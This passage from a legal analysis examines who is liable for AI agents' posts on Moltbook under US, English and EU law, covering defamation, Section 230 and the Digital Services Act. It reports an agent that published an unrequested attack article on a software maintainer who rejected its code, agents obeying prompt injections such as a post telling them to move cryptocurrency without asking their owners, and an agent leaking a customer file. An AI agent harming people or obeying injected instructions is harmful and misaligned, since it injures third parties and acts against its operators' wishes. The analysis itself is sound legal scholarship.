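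Under the section, a defendant may still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. The third operator could therefore argue that the instruction was a reasonable precaution, or that the model's developer was partly to blame. AB 316 also creates no new duty, so the plaintiff must still rely on an existing one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill describes one such duty, the general duty in section 1714 to use ordinary care in managing one's property.

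The argument the statute forbids may be hard to separate from the one it permits. It bars a defendant from arguing "the agent did it, not me" but allows "no reasonable person would have expected the agent to do that," and a competent lawyer can often turn the first into the second. The statute probably matters most in marginal cases, by preventing a defendant from treating the agent's autonomy as a complete defense.

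### Defamation when nobody read the post

Defamation is the natural claim for the builder, since the injury is to reputation. But a post the operator never read causes more difficulty for this claim than for any other, because liability under US law depends on what the operator knew or should have known.

In the United States, a private person suing for defamation must usually prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. The law does not treat a program as having knowledge, so a court would have to look at the operator's knowledge.

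Actual malice is very hard to prove when the operator never saw the post and so cannot have doubted it. The most likely exception is an operator who arranged not to find out, because US courts accept deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of malice. Negligence is easier to establish, because a court can ask whether it was careless to let an agent publish unchecked claims about named people. The English taskforce reasons similarly about negligent false statements by chatbots. Slaughter and May reports that it suggests looking for carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than in the output.

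OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), one of the first important US rulings on AI and defamation, but the ruling gives operators little reassurance. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) attributes the result largely to the facts of the case. ChatGPT's false statement reached one person, who knew the tool's limits, had seen several warnings, and concluded that the statement was false. A post on a public site may reach thousands of people who have no reason to doubt it.

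English law does not require a libel claimant to prove that the publisher was careless or dishonest about whether the statement was true. *AI liability in defamation Part II* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) lists what the claimant must show, including that the statement referred to them, reached a third party, and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The main issue is then who counts as the publisher. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) reports that, as of November 2025, no UK court had given judgment on a libel claim over AI-generated content.

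The taskforce proposes that a publisher is anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya reports that a person is more likely to count as a publisher if they reviewed the output before it appeared, or deliberately deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A hobbyist who doesn't review their agent's posts fits neither description. Checking posts therefore helps an operator defend a negligence claim but makes them more likely to count as a publisher in a libel claim. A court could reduce this conflict by finding that someone who tells an agent to post in public has authorized its posts in general.

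### The attack on the maintainer

The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that wrote an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, most resembles the operator who wrote a vague persona. MJ Rathbun's operator says nobody ordered the article or read it before it was published. If the operator did order it, the case is as simple as the rival builder's.

If the account is true, the operator chose to run the agent and gained at least the results of an experiment. Whether the operator could have foreseen the harm is less clear. An agent told to blog often, stand its ground and answer strangers without asking first could be expected to criticize someone who rejected its code. But none of those instructions was overtly malicious, and few people in February 2026 had heard of an agent researching and attacking a volunteer. Anyone who sets up a similar agent today will find it much harder to argue that they couldn't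 have foreseen such an attack, because the case was widely reported.

The stronger criticism is that the operator kept the agent running and left the article online after learning of the negative reaction, when ignorance could no longer explain it. Under a traditional rule in US law, people can be liable for knowingly leaving defamatory material on property they control, though it is uncertain how far courts would apply this to a blog.

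Even so, a claim by Shambaugh would face obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. Accusations of insecurity and prejudice may count as opinion, so the invented details are the best basis for a suit. A court might treat a maintainer of such widely used software as a public figure in this dispute, and would then require proof of actual malice. Shambaugh has not described losing a job or income. In England, Shambaugh would also have to show serious harm and that the operator was a publisher. The latter would be difficult because the operator did not review the article and does not seem to have run the agent as a business.

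On these facts, the operator seems clearly to blame for supervising the agent poorly. A negligence-based defamation claim in the US is plausible but far from certain to succeed, and someone would first have to identify the operator.

### What Moltbook's terms can settle

Moltbook has changed its rules on who is responsible for what an agent does. Before Meta bought the site, it had five short rules. According to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, under these rules agents were responsible for the content they posted, and humans were expected to monitor and manage their agents. Making agents responsible had no legal effect, because an agent has no money and cannot be sued.

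Moltbook's March 2026 terms made users responsible for their agents. AiNews quotes the new clause: "you are solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". It applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which summarizes reporting by The Verge. The terms also do not guarantee the accuracy of what agents write, and they set a minimum age of 13.

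The clause settles much of the question of responsibility between Moltbook and the user. If a user complains that the site should have restrained the user's own agent, Moltbook can point to the clause. But it may not hold against a minor, since the law often lets minors out of contracts, and a 13-year-old may run an agent.

The builder never agreed to these terms, and a contract generally cannot remove the rights of someone who is not a party to it. The word "solely" therefore does not stop the builder from suing Moltbook, the model's developer or anyone else. It also does not make the user liable to the builder, who would still have to prove defamation or another wrong. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that similar clauses between businesses and their AI suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators".

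The terms could still be evidence in the builder's case. A user who accepted responsibility for an agent's autonomous acts can hardly claim they didn't know it might act autonomously.

### Risks the operator cannot see

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection to placing so much responsibility on an agent's user. The paper is about regulated organizations, such as banks and online platforms, but its point applies more widely. Rules that hold people responsible for an activity assume that they can know its risks and control them. With an AI agent, the user sets the goal and the system chooses the means. Some risks come from earlier decisions by the model's developer or by firms that adapted the model, which may keep what they know confidential. Others appear only when the parts are used together. The user is then liable for risks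 they can neither understand nor control. A hobbyist who installs OpenClaw is in a worse position than a bank, which can at least hire experts and negotiate with suppliers.

English negligence law may add to the operator's burden. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses, which makes those closer to the harm more likely to be sued.

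The usual reply is that choosing an autonomous tool is itself a decision that a person can answer for. Reed and colleagues find this reasoning in European data protection law, where an organization that controls personal data must answer for how it processes them. The Dutch tax authority once used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because deploying such a system and using its results carries responsibility. The same reasoning would apply to the shop owner whose agent leaked a customer file, since the owner decided to give the agent that file.

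The reply works for risks that an operator could have known about when making the choice. An operator can know that a language model may invent facts or obey text from strangers without understanding how the model works, and can then withhold sensitive files, limit what the agent may do, or insist on approving its posts. These are forms of control even though none of them determines what the agent writes. The reply is much weaker when a hidden flaw defeats a sensible precaution, such as when the software ignores an approval setting that the operator switched on. Reed and colleagues would still hold the user primarily responsible, but would give suppliers a share that reflects what they knew and could have prevented.

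They also note that judging people by what they know may discourage users from monitoring their agents closely, because monitoring produces evidence that the user knew about a problem. Courts can counter this in negligence cases by treating a failure to monitor as careless in itself.

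## The platform as host under United States law

The builder whom an agent falsely accused of cheating customers may prefer to sue Moltbook. The agent's operator may be anonymous or have no money, while Moltbook is easy to find and belongs to Meta. The main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 US federal law that protects online services from most claims over what other people post. Congress wrote it with human users in mind, and no court appears to have applied it to a site where the users are AI agents.

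Congress passed the law in response to a single ruling. As the New York Appellate Division recounted in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a court in 1995 held the online service Prodigy liable for its users' defamatory posts because Prodigy had screened out some offensive material, which the court thought made it a publisher. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all, and Congress overturned the result.

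### Three conditions and the exceptions

Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under its central sentence, "no provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". Courts divide this into three conditions:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service. The definition covers any service that gives many users access to a server, so Moltbook meets it easily.
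2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim always does. A negligence claim also does if it really complains that the site should have removed a post, because courts look at the theory behind a claim and not at its name.
3. The information came from someone else. An information content provider is any "person or entity" responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A post can have several such providers, and a site that is one of them loses its protection for that post.

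Section 230 immunity does not require a site to be unaware of a post or to act on complaints, which is a major difference from the European and British rules. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* includes a July 2025 California case in which a website kept accusatory posts online even though their author had agreed to remove them. The court still found the website immune. A separate provision protects a site that removes material in good faith, so Moltbook can delete some agents' posts without becoming liable for the rest.

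Some claims fall outside Section 230's protection. Prosecutors can still enforce federal criminal law against a platform. A photographer whose pictures agents copy can sue for copyright infringement, though courts disagree about whether the exception for intellectual property covers rights under state law. Federal and state communications privacy laws also apply, which could matter for the private messages that Moltbook's open database exposed. Separately, the Take It Down Act penalizes platforms that leave intimate images online after receiving notice, according to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*.

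Section 230 preempts other state laws that conflict with it. California's AB 316, which prevents a defendant from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, therefore cannot allow a claim that Section 230 bars.

### Four kinds of account

Moltbook's position is strongest when an outside operator runs the agent. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses a close parallel, in which someone makes a fake image with ChatGPT and posts it on X. X can say the image came from another person, and it makes no difference that software produced it. Moltbook could say the same about the post by the operator who gave an agent the persona of a fearless consumer champion.

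The answer changes if Moltbook supplies the agent. Suppose the site's own assistant summarized each day's discussions and told readers that the builder was a cheat. Villanueva considers a similar case, Grok, which answers questions on X and belongs to the same company. X can describe Grok as a neutral tool if it only repeats what others have posted, but if Grok writes its own answer, X is at least partly responsible for creating a separate piece of information. Villanueva draws on *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which an appeals court refused to protect a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors. By the same reasoning, Moltbook would be immune for the original accusation but probably not for its assistant's new version of it.

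A stranger who takes over an agent's account is also "another" provider. The third condition does not require the account's owner to have written the post, so Moltbook would keep its protection against the builder's defamation claim. But the operator could sue over the security failure that let the stranger in. That claim does not depend on anything the stranger posted, so it probably falls outside Section 230.

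Moltbook also keeps its protection when nobody can find the operator, because Section 230 requires that someone else provided the content, whether or not the plaintiff can name that person. The builder may therefore have a good claim against an unknown person and none against the company. A request for information may succeed where a claim for damages would fail. In October 2025 an Arizona court found that Section 230 barred most of a suit against GoDaddy, which registers web addresses, but let a demand for a customer's identity continue, partly because GoDaddy had failed to respond to it.

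### Whether an agent is a "person or entity"

The law firm Morrison & Foerster, in *Social Links*, considers how a plaintiff suing Moltbook might get around Section 230. The section protects a platform when the content came from another information content provider, which must be a person or entity. The plaintiff would argue that an agent is software and therefore neither. If no one else provided the post, the argument continues, Moltbook's own system produced it, and Moltbook is being sued for building a system for generating harmful speech.

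A recent ruling supports the claim that an agent is not a person. Amazon had accused the AI company Perplexity of breaking a federal hacking law by letting its shopping agent into Amazon's site. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", Techdirt reported.

But the court held that the customer who used the agent was the one entering Amazon's site. On Moltbook the corresponding person is the operator, who wrote the agent's instructions, usually chose its model and connected it to the site. This seems enough to make the operator responsible "in part" for creating the agent's posts. The parallel is imperfect because the hacking law concerns access to computers, not authorship. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*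 (2026) quotes the court's warning that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

An operator may contribute very little to what an agent posts. Some people install an agent, give it a one-line persona and forget about it. An agent may also publish a private file that its operator never meant to share, and it would be odd to say that the operator "provided" that file to Moltbook. But Moltbook did not write the post either. Morrison & Foerster's argument is strongest if the platform built and deployed the agents, which is generally not true of Moltbook. The firm also notes that if people were posing as agents, this would be an ordinary Section 230 case, since the law was made for human posts.

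### Volokh's worry and Miers's answer

One reply that Morrison & Foerster suggests for Moltbook is that agents function like independent users. Taken literally, this would mean that the agent itself provided the post, so Moltbook would be immune. The operator might be immune too, because Section 230 protects users as well as providers and the post would have come from "another". If so, the builder could sue only the agent, which has no legal existence.

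In 2023, the law professor Eugene Volokh raised the same problem about chatbots, warning that immunity for libelous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone" (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Section 230 already leaves some victims without a remedy in practice, for example when they cannot find an anonymous author, but they still have a claim against someone. Treating the agent as a separate speaker would remove that claim, which is a good reason to treat the operator as the provider instead.

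Jess Miers, another law professor, argues that chatbots "aren't autonomous actors" but tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial choices. Miers concludes that developers at least partly create the output and so cannot claim Section 230's protection for it. Miers would still excuse a developer that had built reasonable safeguards if a user deliberately got around them. Miers also expects that AI will eventually need its own immunity, designed for text with several authors.

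A company has tighter control over its own chatbot than a model developer has over an OpenClaw agent, which gets its personality from its operator and reads text written by strangers. But the law allows several people to be partly responsible for a post, so an operator and a model developer could both count as its creators. If an outside operator's agent ran on a Meta model, Meta would be the host of the agent's post and, on Miers's view, one of its authors.

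Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, has also said that the law provides no defense for content that ChatGPT creates. According to The Regulatory Review, the lawyer Louis Shaheen argues instead that the law's wording protects AI companies because chatbot output stems from users' prompts, though he considers this protection too broad and harmful. AI companies might also argue that their models only remix what other people have written. Volokh's answer, reported in the Daily Journal, is that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before.

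### Material contribution

A site can lose its protection for a post it did not write if it made a "material contribution" to what makes the post unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, about a roommate-matching website. As Villanueva explains, the site required users to answer discriminatory questions and built their profiles from the answers. The Ninth Circuit held that it had helped to develop the illegal part of those profiles. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open box marked "Additional Comments", because it did not tell them what to write there.

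Two rulings from 2025 show how far courts may take this idea. EZ Lynk, an app store for car software, carried programs that defeat emission controls. The Second Circuit refused to protect the store because the government alleged that EZ Lynk had recruited the programs' makers and worked with them before launch. In the other case, a falling branch injured a woman on a tour she had booked through Viator, a travel site that had given the tour a "Badge of Excellence". A California court treated the badge as Viator's own judgment, unlike a star rating that averages customers' scores.

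Moltbook's instruction file could be a material contribution, depending on its contents. The topic suggestions in the early version resemble the open comment box, since an agent could follow them without defaming anyone. A file with instructions to name a dishonest local business would be much closer to the discriminatory questions. One of the actual suggestions, to write about something the agent had helped "your human" with, invites private details. If the shop's agent had responded by describing a customer's order, the customer could argue that Moltbook had asked for the kind of information the agent should have kept private. The customer's argument is stronger than any the builder has, although Moltbook could reply that a harmless answer was easy to give.

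*Roommates.com* also depends on the difference between requiring content and inviting it. A person can ignore a suggested topic, but an agent that fetches a file of instructions may treat every line as an order. This makes Moltbook's suggestions closer to requirements than the same words would be on an ordinary forum. Still, Li found that few posts matched the suggested topics, so the suggestions had little influence on most posts.

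The posting schedule is a weaker basis for a claim. Telling agents to return every few hours makes them write more, but it doesn't make anything they write false or unlawful. Ranking by agents' votes resembles the averaged star rating. But the label "human-verified" is Moltbook's own statement, like Viator's badge. If the label misled someone about who was behind an account, Moltbook could not say that the misleading information came from a user.

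### Rulings on generative AI

Courts have started to decide cases about AI-generated text, but most do not depend on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that plaintiffs usually sue over an AI system's design or its developer's negligence, and that courts resolve these claims under ordinary law. The table lists the main rulings and an earlier one on AI moderation that Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes.

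| Case | Date | What the software did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* | December 2024 | Moderated users' content | Section 230 applied |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 2025 | Held conversations that allegedly harmed a minor | Claims continued, and the court put off deciding defenses based on publishing |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | May 2025 | Made a false statement about a person | OpenAI won under defamation law |
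| *Suddeth v. Meta* | March 2026 | Spread scam advertisements | Section 230 applied |
| *Bouck v. Meta* | March and June 2026 | Wrote text and made images for scam advertisements | Section 230 did not apply, but the claims failed on other grounds |

The two Meta cases are the most useful because the same judge decided them on the same day. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains that both concerned advertisements on Facebook that lured people into buying nearly worthless Chinese stocks. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge held that the scammers alone had created the fraud. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false claims. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the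 scammers' input, but found that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June because of the same argument that had succeeded earlier. They alleged that Meta had helped to make false statements that led people to buy stocks. That made their suit a securities fraud case, which a federal law prevents plaintiffs from bringing under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. The March ruling therefore shows how one trial judge read a set of allegations before anyone had produced evidence.

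The reasoning in *Bouck* is also open to dispute. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because it works the same way whether or not its user is honest. This seems right when the tool improves the wording of a lie that the user typed. It is less convincing when the lie first appears in the tool's output, because a neutral tool such as an empty comment box adds no words of its own. If other courts follow *Bouck*, a platform that offers agents a built-in writing model would take a risk that Moltbook avoids when operators bring their own models.

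Meta also argued that it had not known about the fraud because software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software for this. An operator who never reads an agent's posts could expect a similar answer.

### Recommendations

Courts disagree about whether a platform that recommends a post is still only hosting it. The main decision against the platforms is the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after imitating a video that TikTok's algorithm had placed on her feed. The video was of the "Blackout Challenge", which urges viewers to choke themselves until they pass out.

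The Third Circuit started from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 free speech case in which the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's own speech, not information from "another". It limited this conclusion to recommendations the user had not asked for. If Nylah had found the video through a search, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's videos.

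*Patterson v. Meta* reached the opposite result. The case arose from a 2022 shooting in which a white teenager killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives alleged that several platforms had addicted the killer and fed him racist content. In July 2025 the Appellate Division held that Section 230 barred their claims. The court reasoned that publishers choose what to display and where to put it, and that a site with a large amount of material can hardly display it without ranking it. It also reasoned that, under *Anderson*, platforms that use ranking algorithms would be liable for every defamatory statement by their users, which is what Congress had wanted to prevent.

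The court added that the platforms would win even if *Anderson* were right, because the First Amendment would then protect the recommendations as the platforms' own speech. That argument would help Moltbook less, because the plaintiffs in *Patterson* conceded that the racist content was lawful speech, whereas the First Amendment gives only limited protection to defamation. In August 2026, a federal judge in California questioned whether feeds are speech at all. The judge, ruling in *Meta v. Bonta*, compared them to a mirror of users' own interests, according to a second alert from Crowell & Moring. The platforms have appealed.

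New York's highest court upheld the dismissal in *Patterson* by 4 votes to 3 on 23 November 2026, as Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, but the decision did not settle the dispute over recommendations. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on causation, holding that the attack was too extraordinary a result of the platforms' design. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority opinion is only six paragraphs long and leaves many questions open. One member of the majority, Judge Halligan, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged a wrongfully addictive design.

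Before that ruling, the Knight Institute's brief in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) had proposed a middle position, under which a platform would keep its immunity for recommendations unless it contributed to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying the post. This position fits well with *Roommates.com* and would protect Moltbook's ordinary ranking.

Even under *Anderson*, much would depend on how an agent came to read a post. An agent that asks Moltbook for the newest posts in a named community is doing something like a search. A feed that Moltbook put together by its own standards would be more like TikTok's. Sorting by votes is harder to classify, because the Supreme Court in *Moody* did not decide how to treat algorithms that respond only to what users do. An argument based on *Anderson* might succeed in Pennsylvania, where the decision is binding, but would probably fail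 in California, because the Ninth Circuit has protected recommendations.

### Claims about design

A plaintiff can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how the platform works instead of what its users post. Courts often ask whether the platform could meet the duty in question without checking or removing anyone's content. In September 2025 a federal court in California allowed claims against app stores that processed payments for casino games, because processing a payment is not publishing. A North Carolina court let the state sue TikTok over features such as endless scrolling that allegedly addict children. In Illinois, an appeals court let parents sue the childcare site Care.com over its own promises about background checks.

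These claims have become a serious threat to large platforms. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction are going ahead. In one of the first to reach a verdict, a jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

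The Ninth Circuit also made Section 230 less useful for ending cases early when it ruled in August 2026 that a platform cannot immediately appeal a trial court's rejection of the defense. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services of every size will face long and expensive lawsuits, even where they would eventually win.

Several complaints about Moltbook fit this approach. The open database is the clearest example, because Moltbook could have protected the account keys without reading a single post. It also could have stopped the bursts of spam in its first week without reading posts, by setting a simple limit on posting speed. A claim that Moltbook's instruction file made agents act dangerously would concern the company's own words. A claim that Moltbook should have filtered out prompt injections is different, because filtering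 would require the site to inspect posts and remove some of them, which is the work of a publisher.

The shop owner whose agent leaked a customer file would probably have to make this last kind of claim, since a stranger's post led to the leak. The owner could argue that it is a design claim because Moltbook showed text from strangers to agents that had access to private data. A court might answer that the danger still came from what the stranger wrote.

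If a design claim got past Section 230, the plaintiff would still have to prove causation. The causation reasoning that favored Meta in *Patterson* might not favor Moltbook. Few people who see racist posts plan a massacre, but agents are widely known to obey instructions hidden in what they read, so a harmful response is much easier to foresee.

### The operator as a "user"

Section 230 protects any "provider or user". The protection for users has received much less attention, but it could matter a great deal to operators. Suppose the rival builder's agent publishes the false accusation and the consumer champion's agent reposts it word for word. The second agent's operator has a good argument for immunity, because the operator is a user of Moltbook and the accusation came from someone else. The law contains no exception for users who knew that a statement was false.

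The protection does not cover anything the agent adds. In October 2025 a federal court in Missouri let a case continue against Richard Brattin, a state senator who had reposted a false claim that a man in a photograph was an illegal immigrant responsible for a shooting. Brattin had added a call to close the border, and the court held that he was not immune for "his own post". Technology & Marketing Law Blog criticized the decision because the added words were not defamatory. The court also let a case continue against a second senator, who had added a longer comment about violent immigrants. A Texas appeals court declined, at an early stage, to find a man immune after he republished a news article under his own headline even though he had been told that the article contained errors.

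Operators of agents will often be in a worse position than these people. A language model asked to pass on a story tends to summarize it in new words, and may strengthen the accusation or drop a qualification. The *Bouck* judge treated newly generated language as a new creation even though someone else had supplied the idea. On that view, an operator whose agent paraphrases a libel is at least partly its author. An operator whose agent only upvotes the accusation has a much better defense, because the upvote adds no new statement.

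The immunity would also apply only to claims that treat the operator as a publisher, so it would not help an operator whose agent read a stranger's post and then damaged someone's computer.

### Proposals to change the law

Members of Congress have proposed both to exclude AI from Section 230 and to repeal Section 230 entirely. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove the protection for claims involving generative AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Brown objects that a blanket exclusion would ignore the user's part in producing harmful output. The exclusion could also have a wider effect on an agent-populated platform than its sponsors intended, because nearly every post there involves generative AI. If it covered hosts as well as developers, Moltbook would lose its protection for most of the site, while an ordinary forum carrying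 the same words from human users would keep it.

A proposal by Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham would end Section 230 for every platform two years after becoming law. Supporters argue that Section 230 lets large companies profit from spreading harmful material without being held liable. Opponents expect that platforms would delete lawful speech to avoid lawsuits, or stop accepting users' posts. Morrison & Foerster reports that only one of the earlier reform proposals it surveyed became law, the 2018 exception for sex trafficking. Without Section 230, the builder would still have to prove that Moltbook was at fault for publishing the accusation.

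## The platform as host in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Section 230, Moltbook could leave the false accusation against the builder online even after the builder complained. In Europe, a complaint can change the site's legal position. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on companies that carry or store other people's information, protects a host only if it doesn't know it is storing something illegal or acts quickly once it finds out.

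### The terms of the exemption

The final text of the Act, published by the Council of the European Union, defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". Under Article 6, a host is not liable for this information if the host has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content, or if it removes or blocks the content "expeditiously" after gaining that knowledge. To rely on lack of knowledge against a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

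The exemption applies to any type of liability, but losing it does not make a host liable. The builder would still need a claim under national law, such as Irish defamation law. Even if Moltbook keeps the exemption, a court can order it to take the post down.

The Act covers foreign companies with a "substantial connection" to the EU. A company has this connection if it is established there, has a significant number of users relative to a member state's population, or aims its service at a member state. It is unclear whether Moltbook met this test as a start-up. Meta runs its European business from Ireland, so Meta clearly meets the test if it now provides the service itself.

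### Who provides an agent's post

A recipient is "any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service". An agent is neither, so it cannot be the recipient. The recipient is most likely the operator, who uses Moltbook through the agent much as other people use a site through an app.

The words "at the request of" are harder to apply. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law, says that publication must follow a "direct request" by the recipient who provided the information. An operator who installed Moltbook's skill in February may have made one request before the agent posted hundreds of times without asking. A court could treat the installation as a standing request, and would have good reason to, because without a request Moltbook would not be hosting the posts. It would then lose the exemption but also avoid the duties the Act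 places on hosts, including the duty to accept complaints.

Reed and colleagues see a different problem. They read the Act as requiring one user to provide information and another to request it, and they doubt that someone scrolling through an endless feed has requested anything. The text does not seem to require a request from the person scrolling. It defines dissemination to the public as taking place at the request of the user "who provided the information", which means the poster.

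They also cite an argument by Hacker, Engel and Mauer that is harder to answer. When a user prompts a platform's own AI tool and the result appears on the platform, the user and the platform have produced it together, so it may fall outside the exemption. Bassini and Palumbo make a similar point about chatbots in *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), since the user provides only the prompt and the system generates the rest.

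An OpenClaw agent's operator may likewise have written only a short persona, but the agent's post reaches Moltbook from outside, whereas the chatbot's answer comes from the company whose service the person is using. The post is therefore third-party information to Moltbook, whoever composed it. That would change if Meta offered operators a built-in writing model.

An anonymous operator is still a recipient, and so is an intruder using a stolen account key. Under another recital, offering a system that makes users impossible to identify does not in itself count as facilitating illegal activity. Authorities can order a host to provide information about a user, but only information the host has already collected to run the service. For many Moltbook accounts, this may be little more than an email address and an X account.

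### What a host has to know

General awareness that people misuse a service does not count as specific knowledge. Moltbook therefore does not gain knowledge of any particular post from the 10a Labs estimate that about 1.5 percent of early posts were malicious. A host also does not gain specific knowledge merely because its software indexes posts, offers a search function or recommends posts based on a user's profile. The Act is thus clearer on recommendations than the US courts have been so far, at least where the dispute is about knowledge.

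The usual way to give a host knowledge is to send it a notice. Every host must have a system for receiving notices, which should include:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the sender's name and email address, with an exception for child sexual abuse material
- a statement that the sender believes the notice to be accurate.

A notice establishes knowledge only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". This test helps some victims more than others. A post telling agents to transfer cryptocurrency without asking their owners looks fraudulent, but Moltbook has no way of knowing whether an accusation that a builder cheats customers is true. A notice saying only that the accusation is false may not be enough, so the builder should attach evidence, such as proof that the job described never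 took place.

Agents on Moltbook sometimes post comments warning one another about scams. Such a comment is not a formal notice, and it would give Moltbook knowledge of the scam only if it came to the company's attention. The Act does not settle whether a flag raised by moderation software counts as knowledge. If such flags never counted, a host could avoid acquiring knowledge by automating all its moderation. A court would probably reject that result, as the judge in *Bouck* did when Meta argued that only software had reviewed its advertisements.

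The Act sets no general deadline for removal. One recital mentions 24 hours as a benchmark for handling valid notices about hate speech. An agent that checks Moltbook every 30 minutes would visit 48 times in that period, so a 24-hour response could be far too slow for a planted instruction, even if it is quick enough for hate speech.

### When a host stops being neutral

A host loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the information, if it deliberately works with a user to break the law, or if the user acts under its "authority or control". The Act's example of control is an online marketplace that sets its traders' prices.

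This last rule poses the most serious risk to Moltbook, because many agents periodically fetch its instruction file and follow it. If the file told agents to publish a particular claim, their operators would have no more say over the claim than the traders have over their prices. The current file suggests topics and a schedule but leaves the content to the agent and its operator, who can remove the skill at any time. Control therefore seems hard to prove now, but that could change if Moltbook edited the file to dictate what agents post.

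Moderating posts is much safer. Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption "solely because" it voluntarily looks for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. This deals with the problem that led the US Congress to pass Section 230, although the protection is narrower. If a moderator finds an illegal post, the host knows about it and has to act. A host that uses automated tools should take reasonable steps to keep the tools' error rate low.

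Article 8 forbids authorities to impose on platforms a general duty to monitor users' posts or look for illegal activity. An EU country therefore could not require Moltbook to screen every post for illegal prompt injections, but a court could order it to remove a specific one.

### Whether agents count towards 45 million

The strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms, which have an average of at least 45 million active recipients a month in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks from bots and fake accounts.

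An active recipient is a person or organization that has asked the platform to host information or has been exposed to information on it. An agent is neither a person nor an organization, so it should not count separately. Its operator should count once, even after running a hundred agents on the site without ever visiting it.

Another recital complicates this by allowing platforms to leave out "automated users such as bots or scrapers" if they can do so without further tracking. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) likewise states that platforms "may discount" inauthentic users. This wording suggests that platforms may also choose to count bots. The guidance does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, and it predates sites where bots are the intended users. Counting operators fits the definition better and prevents someone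 from pushing a site over the threshold by automatically registering many accounts.

For Moltbook, the choice makes no practical difference yet. Even if its nearly 2.9 million registered agents all belonged to different Europeans, they would make up about 6 percent of the threshold. Human readers could add more to the count, because people who see posts count even without an account. Users of Meta's other services do not count, since the Act measures each service separately. If Meta made Moltbook a feature of Facebook, which the Commission has already designated as very large, Meta would have to cover the agents in Facebook's risk assessment.

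### The small-company exemption

The Act exempts small companies from an intermediate set of duties, including handling appeals against moderation decisions, taking part in out-of-court dispute settlement, giving priority to notices from approved organizations and protecting minors. A small company has fewer than 50 staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Moltbook almost certainly qualified for the exemption before Meta bought it.

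The exemption never affected Moltbook's liability for posts, because Article 6 applies to hosts of every size. Small hosts must also accept notices and give reasons when they remove a post. Before the sale, the builder could have sent Moltbook a valid notice but would have had no right to an internal appeal if Moltbook had rejected it.

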